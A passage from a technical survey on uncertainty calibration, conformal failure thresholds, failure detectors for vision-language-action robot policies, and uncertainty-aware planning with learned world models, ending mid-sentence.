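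Disagreement between ensemble members can help locate the cases that need more correction. A single temperature T can't take this disagreement into account, because it changes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together. If an ensemble overestimates the noise in familiar cases and underestimates epistemic uncertainty in unfamiliar ones, any change in T makes one of the two errors worse.

Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, therefore use two constants. Let fₘ be the logits of member m and f̄ the average over all M members. The calibrated prediction is

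p = (1/M) Σ softmax([(1 − c₂) · f̄ + c₂ · fₘ] / c₁).

The constant c₁ works like a temperature for each member and mainly adjusts the aleatoric uncertainty. The constant c₂ moves the members further from their average if it is above 1 and closer to it if it is below 1. Both are fitted by minimizing the negative log-likelihood on held-out examples.

The next table shows the effect for two members and two outcomes, success and failure. Each member's logit is the difference between its scores for the two outcomes. The average logit is 2 for both the familiar and the unfamiliar push, but the members agree only on the familiar one.

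| Method | Familiar push (logits 2 and 2) | Unfamiliar push (logits 3 and 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| One temperature, T = 2 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| JUCAL, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3 | 0.88 | 0.63 |

JUCAL lowers the confidence only where the members disagree, and it can change the order of cases as well as their probabilities.

Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL mainly on ensembles of language models fine-tuned to classify text. It reduced the negative log-likelihood by up to 15 percent compared with earlier calibration methods. On most of the 12 datasets, an ensemble of five models with JUCAL did better than an ensemble of 50 with temperature scaling. In ensembles of 50, epistemic uncertainty shrank on all six tasks when the models had ten times as much training data, as it should.

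The outputs in these tests were class labels, while a latent state is continuous. CLEAR, a 2025 method by Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, applies the idea of two constants to continuous outputs. In either form, the method can only enlarge existing disagreement, so it can't correct a mistake that all members share.

### Conformal thresholds

Often a robot does not need a probability, only a decision to continue or stop. Conformal prediction chooses the threshold for that decision from n held-out scores. It sorts them from smallest to largest and takes the one with rank

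k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the acceptable rate of false alarms and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 scores and 95 percent coverage, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

A counting argument explains the formula. A new score can take any of 100 positions among the 99 old ones. If the new case comes from the same conditions as the old ones, all the positions are equally likely, and in 95 of them the new score is no higher than the 95th smallest old score. The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally probable, but no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model.

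The 95 percent coverage is an average over many sets of held-out scores. For a single set of 99, the true coverage typically differs from 95 percent by about 2 percentage points. With fewer than 19 scores, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores, so no finite threshold can guarantee 95 percent.

The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar cases but does not ensure that unfamiliar ones are caught. A random number used as the score would satisfy the guarantee by raising an alarm in 5 percent of familiar cases, but it would also flag only 5 percent of unfamiliar ones. Yu and colleagues warn that, for world models, calibration alone guarantees neither the detection of unfamiliar transitions nor physical safety.

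Developers with recordings of failures can instead set a threshold that limits the share of failures the predictor misses. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) does this for a robot that handles a bottle and might spill its contents. The world model estimates the probability of a spill at each step of a proposed action sequence. The calibration set contains only sequences that caused a spill, and the threshold ensures that the robot accepts at most a share α of similar new sequences. Under-represented regions lack the recorded failures that this method needs.

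### Why trajectories need their own calibration

The steps of a single push are not exchangeable. Each one follows from the step before, and neighbouring frames look almost the same. A threshold with a 5 percent false-alarm rate per step also says little about a whole episode. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 steps would be

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92.

Real alarms tend to come in clusters, so the true figure is usually lower, but the per-step threshold does not reveal how much lower.

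Dependence between examples can also make the threshold too low. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) shows this with predictions of how long turbofan engines will last. A standard conformal method covered 96 percent of outcomes for new engines when it was calibrated on engines that the model had not trained on. When the calibration data were drawn at random from all measurements, so that the same engines appeared in training and calibration, coverage fell to 90 percent overall and from 90 to 78 percent in the worst-covered range of remaining lifetimes. A robot developer who divides the frames of one recording between training and calibration risks the same error.

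The usual solution is to treat each trajectory as one example and reduce its scores to a single number, such as the maximum:

Mᵢ = max over t of sₜ.

The threshold then comes from the sorted maxima, and the counting argument applies to whole trajectories. With 99 successful recordings and α = 0.05, a new successful trajectory has at most a 5 percent chance of any false alarm. However, the threshold is higher and the method needs more data, since 99 frames are no longer enough. The recordings should also be about as long as the episodes in use, because a longer episode has more chances to reach a high score.

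*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets such a threshold separately for each camera view, so the guarantee covers each view by itself. With two cameras and α = 0.05, the chance of a false alarm from at least one of them could be as high as 10 percent.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* shows how few recordings a real project may have. The developers of a two-armed robot that plugged in data-centre cables had 7 successful trajectories for setting the threshold, 7 more for testing it, and 9 failures. They aimed to accept 85 percent of the successful trajectories. With the world model's uncertainty as the score, the system accepted 87.9 percent on average and flagged 95.1 percent of the failures.

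However, the first figure had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across data splits. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 16 points if the threshold were the largest of seven scores. With two simpler statistical scores, the system accepted fewer than 70 percent of the successful trajectories.

A single threshold for the whole episode can be too lenient during easy stages. For example, the normal score might average 0.1 while the arm approaches the block and 0.5 during contact. A threshold of 0.7 would suit the contact stage but miss a suspicious 0.4 during the approach. Rolland and colleagues let the threshold follow the average score of successful episodes over time. They set the margin above that average using the largest deviation in each calibration episode. If the margin is 0.2, the thresholds are 0.3 for the approach and 0.7 for contact, so the robot flags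 the 0.4. They call their false-alarm rate approximate because they leave out the small-sample correction, the "+1" in the rank formula.

*Foresight* (2026) also uses a time-varying threshold. A network trained on both successful and failed episodes computes the failure score from a world model's latent states, but the guarantee still covers only false alarms on successful episodes. Seo and colleagues instead allow a small share of high scores in each trajectory, which makes their threshold less sensitive to a single noisy step.

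Trajectory-level calibration can also determine how much error a planner should allow for. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* applies this calibration to surprise, the KL divergence between the predicted and observed latent states. The resulting limit on surprise defines a range of possible next states around each prediction, and the planner prepares for bad outcomes within that range.

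All of these methods still require new trajectories to resemble the calibration trajectories. Worn hardware, a drifting sensor or a different operator can violate that requirement, and so can a planner that selects actions the original policy rarely took. In Mittal and Gupta, a change in the mix of movements alone caused the loss of coverage.

### Weighting for a known shift

If developers know how the mix of inputs has changed, they can correct for it. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019, gives more weight to calibration cases that are common in use. The weight of an input x is the ratio of its densities in use and in calibration:

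w(x) = p_use(x) / p_cal(x).

As *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) sets out, calibration case i then counts for a share

w(xᵢ) / (Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x))

of the total, where the sum runs over the calibration cases and x is the new input. The new case's own share goes to an infinite score, because its error is still unknown. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated shares reach 95 percent.

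Suppose the calibration set has 90 slow pushes and 10 fast ones, but half the pushes in use are fast. Each fast push gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each slow one 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, so the 100 weights add up to 100. A new fast push adds another 5, which makes its share of the total weight 5/105, or 4.8 percent. This is just below 5 percent, so a finite threshold exists.

If 80 percent of the pushes in use are fast, the weight rises to 8 and the share to 8/108, or 7.4 percent. Because this exceeds 5 percent, no finite threshold can reach 95 percent. A forecast's interval then becomes infinitely wide and tells the user nothing. An alarm's threshold becomes one that no score can exceed, so the alarm would never sound, and the robot has to treat the infinite threshold itself as a reason to stop.

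The effective sample size,

(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

shows how much calibration data remains after weighting. The 100 pushes are worth about 36 in the first case and 16 in the second.

The method assumes that the mix of inputs has changed but the relation between inputs and outcomes has not. A steel block painted to look like wood violates this assumption. Its image is as common as before, so the weights stay the same while the errors grow. The method also requires calibration examples from every region the robot will visit.

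Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods, each with a target coverage of 95 percent, on seven engineering datasets. The datasets cover subjects such as concrete strength and ship resistance, but not robots. In the mild shift, the new conditions overlapped with the old ones, while in the severe shift they lay outside the training range or involved a new fault or season. The table gives the average coverage for four of the methods.

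| Method | No shift | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst subgroup | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Conformal, fixed width | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Conformal, adaptive width | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Weighted conformal, adaptive width | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Weighting worked well under the mild shift, including in the worst subgroup. Under the severe shift, the weighted method gave no answer in 85 percent of cases, and the 0.88 figure includes only the cases it answered. Withholding an answer was mostly appropriate, because the calibration data contained no information about those conditions. But the answers it gave could still be wrong. On the concrete data, it answered 3 percent of cases, and coverage on those was only 67 percent.

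Under the mild shift, the method refused because effective samples were small, not because the estimated weights were wrong. Lawal and colleagues could compute the exact weights on six datasets, and with those the method refused in 28 percent of cases, compared with 26 percent with the estimated weights.

The ensemble's results resemble Singh's for the four-legged robot. Under the severe shift, the width of the ensemble's intervals still had a typical rank correlation of 0.65 with the error, but the intervals were much too narrow. Lawal and colleagues suggest that rescaling could fix this if outcomes from the new conditions were available, but they did not test whether a factor fitted on the old conditions would work.

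Weights are harder to estimate for latent states than for the short lists of measurements in these datasets. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) identifies computing such ratios in high-dimensional spaces as a main obstacle to using weighted methods in practice. One can train a classifier to distinguish calibration embeddings from new ones and derive the ratio from its output, but this requires first collecting a sample from the new conditions.

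*Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) allows for errors in the weights by giving each one a range of possible values. The predicted bands cover the whole range, so they widen under stronger shifts and narrow as the sample grows. In one experiment, on designing biological molecules, the model's predictions influence which molecules come next. A planner creates similar feedback when it uses its world model to choose actions.

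### Adapting to an unknown shift

When conditions change gradually in an unknown way, recent data are often the best guide. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes a version of conformal prediction that gives more weight to recent calibration scores. This works if the next few minutes resemble the last few hours, but it fails when a robot suddenly encounters a new material.

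Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the threshold after every outcome. Let missₜ be 1 if the outcome at step t falls outside the stated interval and 0 otherwise. The target α stays fixed, while the working level αₜ changes:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − missₜ).

With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0095, which makes the next interval wider. A hit raises it by 0.0005, which makes the next interval slightly narrower. The two effects balance when there is one miss for every 19 hits, a miss rate of 5 percent.

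This holds for any sequence of data, with no need for exchangeability or weights, but only over the long run. If αₜ starts at α = 0.05, the average miss rate over T steps differs from the target by at most

(0.95 + γ) / (γT).

For γ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.01 after 10,000 steps. After 50 steps it is 1.92, which guarantees nothing because a rate cannot be off by more than 1. The average can also hide errors in a sparse region, as the ECE can. If fast pushes are rare, a robot that is nearly always right on slow pushes could miss on every fast one and still meet its target.

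The method also needs the true outcome after each step. For one-step latent predictions, the next camera image provides it. For a ten-step plan, the outcome becomes known only if the robot carries out the plan, so the correction may come too late to prevent an accident.

Applying the same rule to an alarm can defeat its purpose. If a program adjusts the threshold to keep the alarm rate at 5 percent, a lasting change such as a slippery floor will first set off many alarms. The program will then raise the threshold until alarms are rare again, even if the world model's predictions are still just as wrong.

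## Confidence and failure detection in robot policies

The user of a robot policy mainly wants to know whether the whole task will succeed. Early warning of failure can come from the probabilities the policy assigns to its commands or from the embeddings inside its network.

### Token probabilities as a forecast of success

Zollo and Zemel tested whether command probabilities can forecast success. They ran four VLA models (OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA) on four task suites from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. Each suite has 10 tasks with 50 starting arrangements each, or 500 trials. They also ran two compressed versions of OpenVLA on three of the suites, making 22 combinations of model and suite in all.

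Confidence was the average token probability for the model's first command, before the robot moved. The tokens represent different things in different models. OpenVLA uses one token for each of the seven dimensions of a command, and MolmoAct uses several per dimension. UniVLA picks four tokens from a learned set of 16, and NORA compresses a whole sequence of commands into tokens, so their tokens don't correspond to individual dimensions.

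This average is only a proxy for the chance of success, because it concerns just the next command. If a block can be approached equally well from the left or the right, each direction may get a probability of 0.5 even though both lead to success. The model can also be nearly certain of a command that moves the wrong block.

### Success rate and calibration

The table gives the success rate and the ECE for the four full-size models. The suite called 10 contains the longest tasks.

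| Suite | OpenVLA | MolmoAct | UniVLA | NORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 83%, 0.088 | 86%, 0.113 | 97%, 0.162 | 89%, 0.099 |
| Object | 88%, 0.060 | 94%, 0.046 | 96%, 0.082 | 96%, 0.210 |
| Goal | 76%, 0.151 | 85%, 0.129 | 96%, 0.116 | 88%, 0.065 |
| 10 | 53%, 0.381 | 77%, 0.175 | 93%, 0.134 | 67%, 0.184 |

OpenVLA and MolmoAct are better calibrated on the suites where they succeed more often. UniVLA and NORA don't show this pattern, and NORA has its worst ECE, 0.210, on the suite where it succeeds most. Only 4 percent of those trials failed, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.04 of that error, and the rest is underconfidence. Zollo and Zemel suggest that probabilities track success better in OpenVLA and MolmoAct because their tokens directly represent parts of the command, but they have not tested this explanation.

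In all four models, the Brier score got worse as the failure rate rose. Some of this follows from the failure rate alone, because if a fraction p of the trials succeed, a constant forecast of p has a Brier score of p(1 − p), which rises as p falls from 1 to 0.5. This constant forecast is also a useful baseline, and it had a lower (better) Brier score than the model's confidence in all 22 combinations. For OpenVLA on Spatial, the constant forecast scored 0.142 and the model's confidence scored 0.150.

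A real user may not know the success rate in advance, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. But Zollo and Zemel also replaced each trial's confidence with the model's own average for that suite, and the Brier score generally changed little. Differences in confidence between trials before the robot moves therefore contain little information about which trials will fail.

### Confidence during the episode

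Confidence was more useful partway through an episode than at the start. Zollo and Zemel measured it throughout each episode for OpenVLA and one compressed version of it on three task suites. ECE and the Brier score improved until about halfway, then levelled off or got worse. The gap in average confidence between successful and failed trials also tended to be largest around halfway. UniVLA's calibration similarly improved and then worsened.

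The late decline shows the limits of using confidence in the next movement as a proxy for task success. Once a bottle has fallen over, the task may be impossible to complete, but the policy can still have high confidence in its next movement. Averaging all the confidence values since the start improved the Brier score as the episode went on, but generally made the ECE worse. Near the end, the trials with the lowest averages almost always failed, even though those averages were still high.

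An operator could not directly use the halfway point, because it depends on how long the episode will last. Using it also makes failures easier to detect, because LIBERO ends an episode as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failing one run to the time limit. If a success takes 200 steps and a failure runs for 500, their halfway points are at steps 100 and 250, so the failing robot has had more time to make a visible mistake.

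### Rephrased instructions and separate corrections

A VLA model's confidence also depends on the wording of the instruction. Zollo and Zemel had a language model write 20 versions of each instruction, such as "lift the black bowl" for "pick up the black bowl". The robot still followed the original instruction, but they averaged the model's confidence over the 20 versions.

For OpenVLA, this reduced the ECE from 0.088 to 0.053 on Spatial, from 0.060 to 0.036 on Object and from 0.151 to 0.116 on Goal. The ECE of the other three models, tested only on Spatial, changed much less, and MolmoAct's rose slightly. OpenVLA's Brier score improved by only 3 to 4 percent, so the method mostly corrected the overall level of confidence and did little to identify the trials that would fail.

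The new wording often changed the planned movement too. All six motion values matched those for the original instruction in only 10 to 43 percent of cases, depending on the suite. The averaged confidence therefore partly describes movements that the robot does not make.

Zollo and Zemel's other correction, action-wise Platt scaling, fits a separate Platt map to each dimension of the command. If p_d is the probability of the token chosen for dimension d, the corrected confidence is

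c = (1/D) Σ σ(α_d · p_d + β_d), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The separate maps make sense because the ECE differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions. A wrist rotation, for example, may be much rarer in the training data than opening the gripper. In tests with MolmoAct and three versions of OpenVLA, separate maps fitted on 20 percent of the trials consistently gave a lower ECE on the rest than a single Platt map, in some cases by almost 20 percent. They can also change how trials rank by confidence, which a single map cannot.

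All of these experiments used simulated tasks on which the models had been fine-tuned, and the trials for fitting and testing came from the same suites. The experiments therefore do not show whether either correction still works under distribution shift.

### Detectors that learn from successes alone

A separate detector can use information beyond the command probabilities. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) train a detector only on successful demonstrations, because failures are hard to collect and can happen in many ways. Their method, FAIL-Detect, computes a score from the policy's observations, its planned actions or both, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a conformal threshold that varies over the episode.

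Xu and colleagues compared nine scores and found that a new one, logpZO, was the most consistent. For an observation o, logpZO is the squared length of a flow's output, ‖Z(o)‖², without the log-determinant that an ordinary flow density includes.

They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. Random guessing gives 50 percent. The best detection score in each setting averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on a real two-armed robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they picked the best score after the test. With most scores, the average alarm came before a successful episode would normally have finished.

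The detector performed worse in unfamiliar scenes. In one real-world test, the robot had to fold a crumpled towel with a blue spatula next to it. In another, it had to clean up a spill with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones. The robot sometimes succeeded, but most scores raised too many false alarms when their thresholds were set on familiar scenes, in some cases flagging nearly every successful episode.

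Setting the alarm thresholds using successful runs in the new scene reduced false alarms, but the robot would first have to complete those runs without a reliable alarm. Xu and colleagues note that many of the successes in unfamiliar scenes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

### Unfamiliarity and failure

A robot can succeed with a towel it has never seen and drop an object it has handled many times. Unfamiliarity and failure are therefore different things to detect. Suppose a robot completes 100 episodes in a familiar scene and 100 in an unfamiliar one:

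| Outcome | Familiar scene | Unfamiliar scene |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 90 | 50 |
| Failure | 10 | 50 |

A detector that flags every unfamiliar episode and no familiar one has an AUROC of 1.00 for detecting unfamiliarity. As a failure detector, it catches 50 of the 60 failures but also stops 50 of the 140 successes, and its AUROC is 0.74. Within either scene, every episode gets the same score and the AUROC is 0.50, so the 0.74 comes entirely from the difference in success rates between the scenes.

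People often give vision-language-action (VLA) models new tasks. *SAFE* (2025) reports that most leading VLA models succeed in 30 to 60 percent of real-world attempts at new instructions. An alarm that stopped the robot on every unfamiliar task would also stop all the attempts that would have succeeded.

The detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* requires both unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions before predicting a failure. It measures uncertainty by sampling many action sequences and computing their entropy. Variance would be misleading because a policy that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right has high variance even when both routes are safe. Requiring both conditions prevents some false alarms, but the detector will miss failures in which the robot confidently makes the wrong movement.

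### Detectors that also learn from failures

Training on failures lets a detector learn which unusual states are harmful. The detector in *SAFE* takes the output of a VLA model's last hidden layer, before the model converts it into commands. At every step, a small network turns this embedding into a failure score. This network either has two layers and keeps a running total of its outputs, or is recurrent and retains information from earlier steps. The detector is trained on successful and failed episodes from several tasks, each labeled only with its final outcome.

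The study tested the VLA models OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀-FAST in simulation. On a real Franka arm, π₀-FAST performed 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed episodes of each. The detector was trained on 10 of these tasks, and the other three served as unseen tasks. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing failed episodes from successful ones.

| Score | Simulation, seen | Simulation, unseen | Real arm, seen | Real arm, unseen |
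|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine) | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Learned detector, recurrent | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Learned detector, two layers | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

Average token probability was close to chance throughout, although its simulation figures cover only the two models that output tokens. The nearest-neighbour and logpZO scores did better, but here they were computed by comparing each embedding with both successful and failed episodes, so the table doesn't show how well they work when trained on successes alone.

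On unseen real tasks, the learned detector had an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.60 for nearest neighbours. Its AUROC varied by about 0.06 depending on which tasks were unseen, so this advantage is uncertain. It scored much higher on seen tasks, which suggests that much of what it learned was specific to those tasks.

Episode length can make failure detectors look better than they are. In LIBERO, failed episodes always run to the time limit, so a detector that only counted steps would separate them perfectly from successes. The *SAFE* comparison avoids this by scoring every episode of a task only up to the length of the shortest one.

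With π₀-FAST on LIBERO, after the first step the detector had already flagged 40 percent of the runs that would go on to fail. Little can have gone wrong by then, so it may have been responding to a difficult task or starting arrangement.

False alarms were harder to control on unseen tasks. With thresholds calibrated on seen tasks, the false-alarm rate was close to its target on two of the five benchmarks and above it on the other three. This can happen when new episodes differ from the calibration episodes.

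### Early warning signals in OpenVLA

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested whether embeddings also reveal when a failure is near. They ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO tasks, with 100 episodes per condition, and changed only the camera image, by adding a black rectangle, shifting the picture or altering its colours. The rectangle reduced the success rate from 57 to 17 percent.

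In failed episodes with the rectangle, a linear classifier trained on activations from layer 16 of the network separated the final 15 steps before failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. A baseline that measured how much the planned actions changed when the image moved slightly scored 0.496. Without retraining, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.689 on failures with the shifted image.

Strangely, none of the 100 episodes with altered colours failed, although 43 of the 100 ordinary ones did. This condition therefore could not test whether the classifier detects failures.

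The high AUROC also overstates how well the classifier would work as an alarm. The training and test episodes shared the same tasks, starting arrangements and random seed. Because the comparison covered only failed episodes, the classifier could also have learned to recognize the late stages of a task. When the threshold was set so that 5 percent of ordinary steps exceeded it, the classifier gave an average of 3.32 warnings per ordinary episode. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since many ordinary episodes failed.

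Longer warning times did not indicate better failure detection. In a test where each warning briefly interrupted the robot, the layer-10 classifier warned an average of 335 steps before failure, compared with 182 for the layer-16 classifier, but its AUROC was much lower (0.557 versus 0.815). A detector that raises alarms almost at random will often raise one early in a failing episode and appear to have predicted the failure. Warning times are therefore comparable only between detectors with similar false-alarm rates.

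### Newer comparisons

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) combines two scores that need no failure data. One is the Mahalanobis distance of the policy's last-layer features from the training data. The other measures how much the policy changes its plan. If a policy plans ten movements, carries out five and then plans again, the score compares the five movements left over from the old plan with the first five of the new one, then divides the difference by how far the arm is moving. A 2-centimetre difference scores 0.5 during a 4-centimetre movement and 0.1 during a 20-centimetre one.

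The detector raises an alarm if either score is too high. This catches more failures than requiring both to be high, but the false-alarm rate can be as high as the sum of the two scores' rates.

The comparison also introduces a measure of warning time. A failure detected halfway through an episode counts as 0.5, and a missed failure counts as 1. A detector that catches half of the failures at 0.2 and misses the rest averages 0.6, which is worse than the 0.5 average of a detector that catches all of them at 0.5. The full measure combines these averages over many thresholds, according to the precision at each one, which is the share of flagged episodes that fail.

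The table shows average results on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes, for two VLA models. A higher precision–recall area and a lower warning-time score are better.

| Score | X-VLA, precision–recall | X-VLA, warning time | π₀.₅, precision–recall | π₀.₅, warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action entropy (32 samples) | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Plan consistency (32 samples) | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
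| Plan consistency (one sample) | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Distance or one-sample consistency | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

Plan consistency with 32 samples had the highest area under the precision–recall curve for X-VLA and the lowest for π₀.₅, so a detector that works for one policy may fail for another. Random guessing gives an area equal to the share of episodes that fail, so the areas for two policies are not directly comparable, but the ranking of detectors within each policy is still informative.

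The combined detector ranked in the top three on nearly all tasks, including six real-world ones, and added only 1 to 2 percent to the computing time. But on a real kitchen task with π₀.₅, one of its components, one-sample consistency, did better alone, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.99 against 0.74 for the combined detector. Seligmann and colleagues also warn that the combined detector can miss failures in which both the features and the plan stay consistent, such as when the robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

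*Foresight* uses a world model's predictions instead of the policy's internal embeddings. The world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the next latent states from the policy's planned commands, and a transformer scores the sequence of predictions. At run time the method needs only images and commands, so it works with policies whose embeddings are unavailable.

The detector's balanced accuracy was 0.94 on LIBERO's long tasks, 0.80 on longer assembly-style tasks such as stacking six cubes, and 0.78 on household tasks that averaged more than 8,000 steps. The best competing method reached 0.64 on the household tasks. These figures use the false-alarm setting that gave the best result in cross-validation, so a setting chosen in advance might do worse. The AUROC, which does not depend on that choice, was 0.76 on the household tasks, against 0.72 for the best competing method. On real robots, a version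 that judged each moment separately performed close to chance, which suggests the detector needs the history of the episode.

### Choosing the label and the metric

A developer who wants to prevent failures should label each episode by its outcome and compute the AUROC separately for each task and scene. Otherwise, as in the example with 200 episodes, a detector can score well by recognizing the scene. The test also needs successful episodes in unfamiliar scenes to reveal the false alarms a novelty detector would raise.

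An outcome label does not show when the failure began. *SAFE* and *Foresight* give every step of a failed episode the same label, including early steps that went well. Labelling the moment of failure by hand is difficult because a robot that freezes may recover, and one that keeps missing an object may still pick it up on the next attempt. Annotators for *SAFE* marked the point at which they would have taken over. The warning-time score in *VLA-FAIL* does not need such a point because it is measured from the start of the episode.

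The definition of failure also varies between benchmarks. *FailBench* (2026) compares 13 failure detectors across several data sources and points out that a result on one benchmark covers one robot, one family of tasks and one definition of failure. A robot that puts a cup in the right place but cracks it might count as a success on one benchmark and a failure on another.

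## Planning and safety filters that use latent uncertainty

An alarm in the middle of a task may come too late, for example after a block has fallen off the table. A world model allows an earlier check because it predicts the outcome of an action before the robot moves. If the prediction is uncertain, the planner can penalize the plan or cut the imagined rollout short. A separate program called a safety filter can replace the action with a more cautious one, or stop the robot and ask a person for help.

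### How planners exploit model errors

Planning makes prediction errors more harmful because the planner tends to choose actions whose predicted outcomes are too optimistic. Suppose 300 candidate pushes would all leave the block 10 centimetres from the mark, and each prediction has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The predictions are correct on average, but the planner picks the push with the smallest predicted distance, typically about 7.1 centimetres. That push is no better than the others, and a longer search would find a prediction that is even more optimistic.

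Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in released world models. After every iteration of the search, they carried out the current plan in the simulator without replanning. On Wall, where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, DINO-WM's plans succeeded in 56 percent of problems after 11 iterations, 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60. The model's predicted cost for these plans kept falling.

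Tian and colleagues also counted the problems that the planner solved at some iteration but failed with its final plan. The table shows six of their 13 combinations. CEM is the cross-entropy method, and MPPI is another planner that samples many action sequences.

| World model | Task | Planner | Solved at some iteration | Failed by final plan | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% |
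| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% |
| LeWorldModel | PushT | CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% |

The share lost overstates the damage somewhat, because a plan that barely succeeds or fails can change outcome between iterations by chance. On Cube, the overall success rate fell only from 68 to 64 percent. The fall on Wall is much larger, partly because some position labels in the released recordings do not match the images, and the planner exploited the resulting errors.

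Novelty scores were almost no help in predicting which plans would fail. Nearest-neighbour distance, applied to the final predicted state, separated failing plans from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube. The search had selected every plan because its predicted final state was close to the goal, so the failing plans looked familiar too. Limiting actions to the range of the training data still left the share lost on Cube at 16 percent, because the planner could combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

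A more successful repair checks whether the predicted states match the planned actions. A small network infers the action from two consecutive predicted states, and the planner adds a penalty if the result differs from the planned action. Each prediction covers five actions, and the two states determine only the sum of those actions, so the check compares sums. This raised success from 39 to 76 percent on Wall and, with replanning, from 70 to 81 percent on Cube. Planning took at most 3.1 percent longer.

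A similar inverse model was useless as a detector in Alrasheed and colleagues' tests. But here the network only has to help rank candidate plans for one problem, and the search produces plans whose actions do not fit their predicted states.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) instead changes the model by fine-tuning DINO-WM on latent states and actions with small perturbations chosen to increase its prediction error. On PushT, this gave the planner a smoother objective to search.

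### Penalising uncertainty

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of recordings, so the policy cannot discover a model's optimistic errors by trying its actions in the real environment. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, addressed this with a reward that falls as uncertainty rises:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a).

Here r is the ordinary reward for action a in state s, u is an estimate of the model's error, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The policy trains inside the learned model on the penalized reward r̃.

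Under certain conditions, the total penalised reward in the model is a lower bound on the total ordinary reward in the real environment. A prediction error matters only if it changes the expected future reward, and λ·u has to be at least as large as that change. The estimate u must therefore never be smaller than the true error. If rewards are at most r_max in size and the discount factor is γ, a sufficient penalty weight is

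λ = γ · r_max / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, λ is 99, so an estimated error of 0.01 reduces the reward by 0.99, almost the largest possible reward for one step.

In practice, MOPO estimates the error from the model's predicted variance, which is not necessarily an upper bound on that error. The guarantee would not hold in rollouts like those of Berger and colleagues, where uncertainty fell as the error grew.

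MOReL, a method from the same year, ends an imagined episode when uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Suppose three steps have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1. With λ = 1, MOPO subtracts 0.8 from the total reward, and the policy may still take this route if the reward is high enough. MOReL with a threshold of 0.5 would end the episode at the second step. MOPO's penalty lets a policy cross a short unfamiliar stretch, but it also lets a large predicted reward outweigh a serious risk.

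*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies MOPO's penalty to a learned robot model to train policies for real robots. Seo and colleagues found the penalty insufficient in a simulated task where a robot arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. A policy trained with an ensemble-based penalty failed in 63 percent of runs, and in 95 percent when the blocks' size, weight and friction varied. They report results for only one penalty weight, so another might have worked better.

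A planner can also apply a penalty each time it searches for a plan. Jing and Boularias do this with a variational autoencoder trained on the same images as the world model. The cost of a plan is

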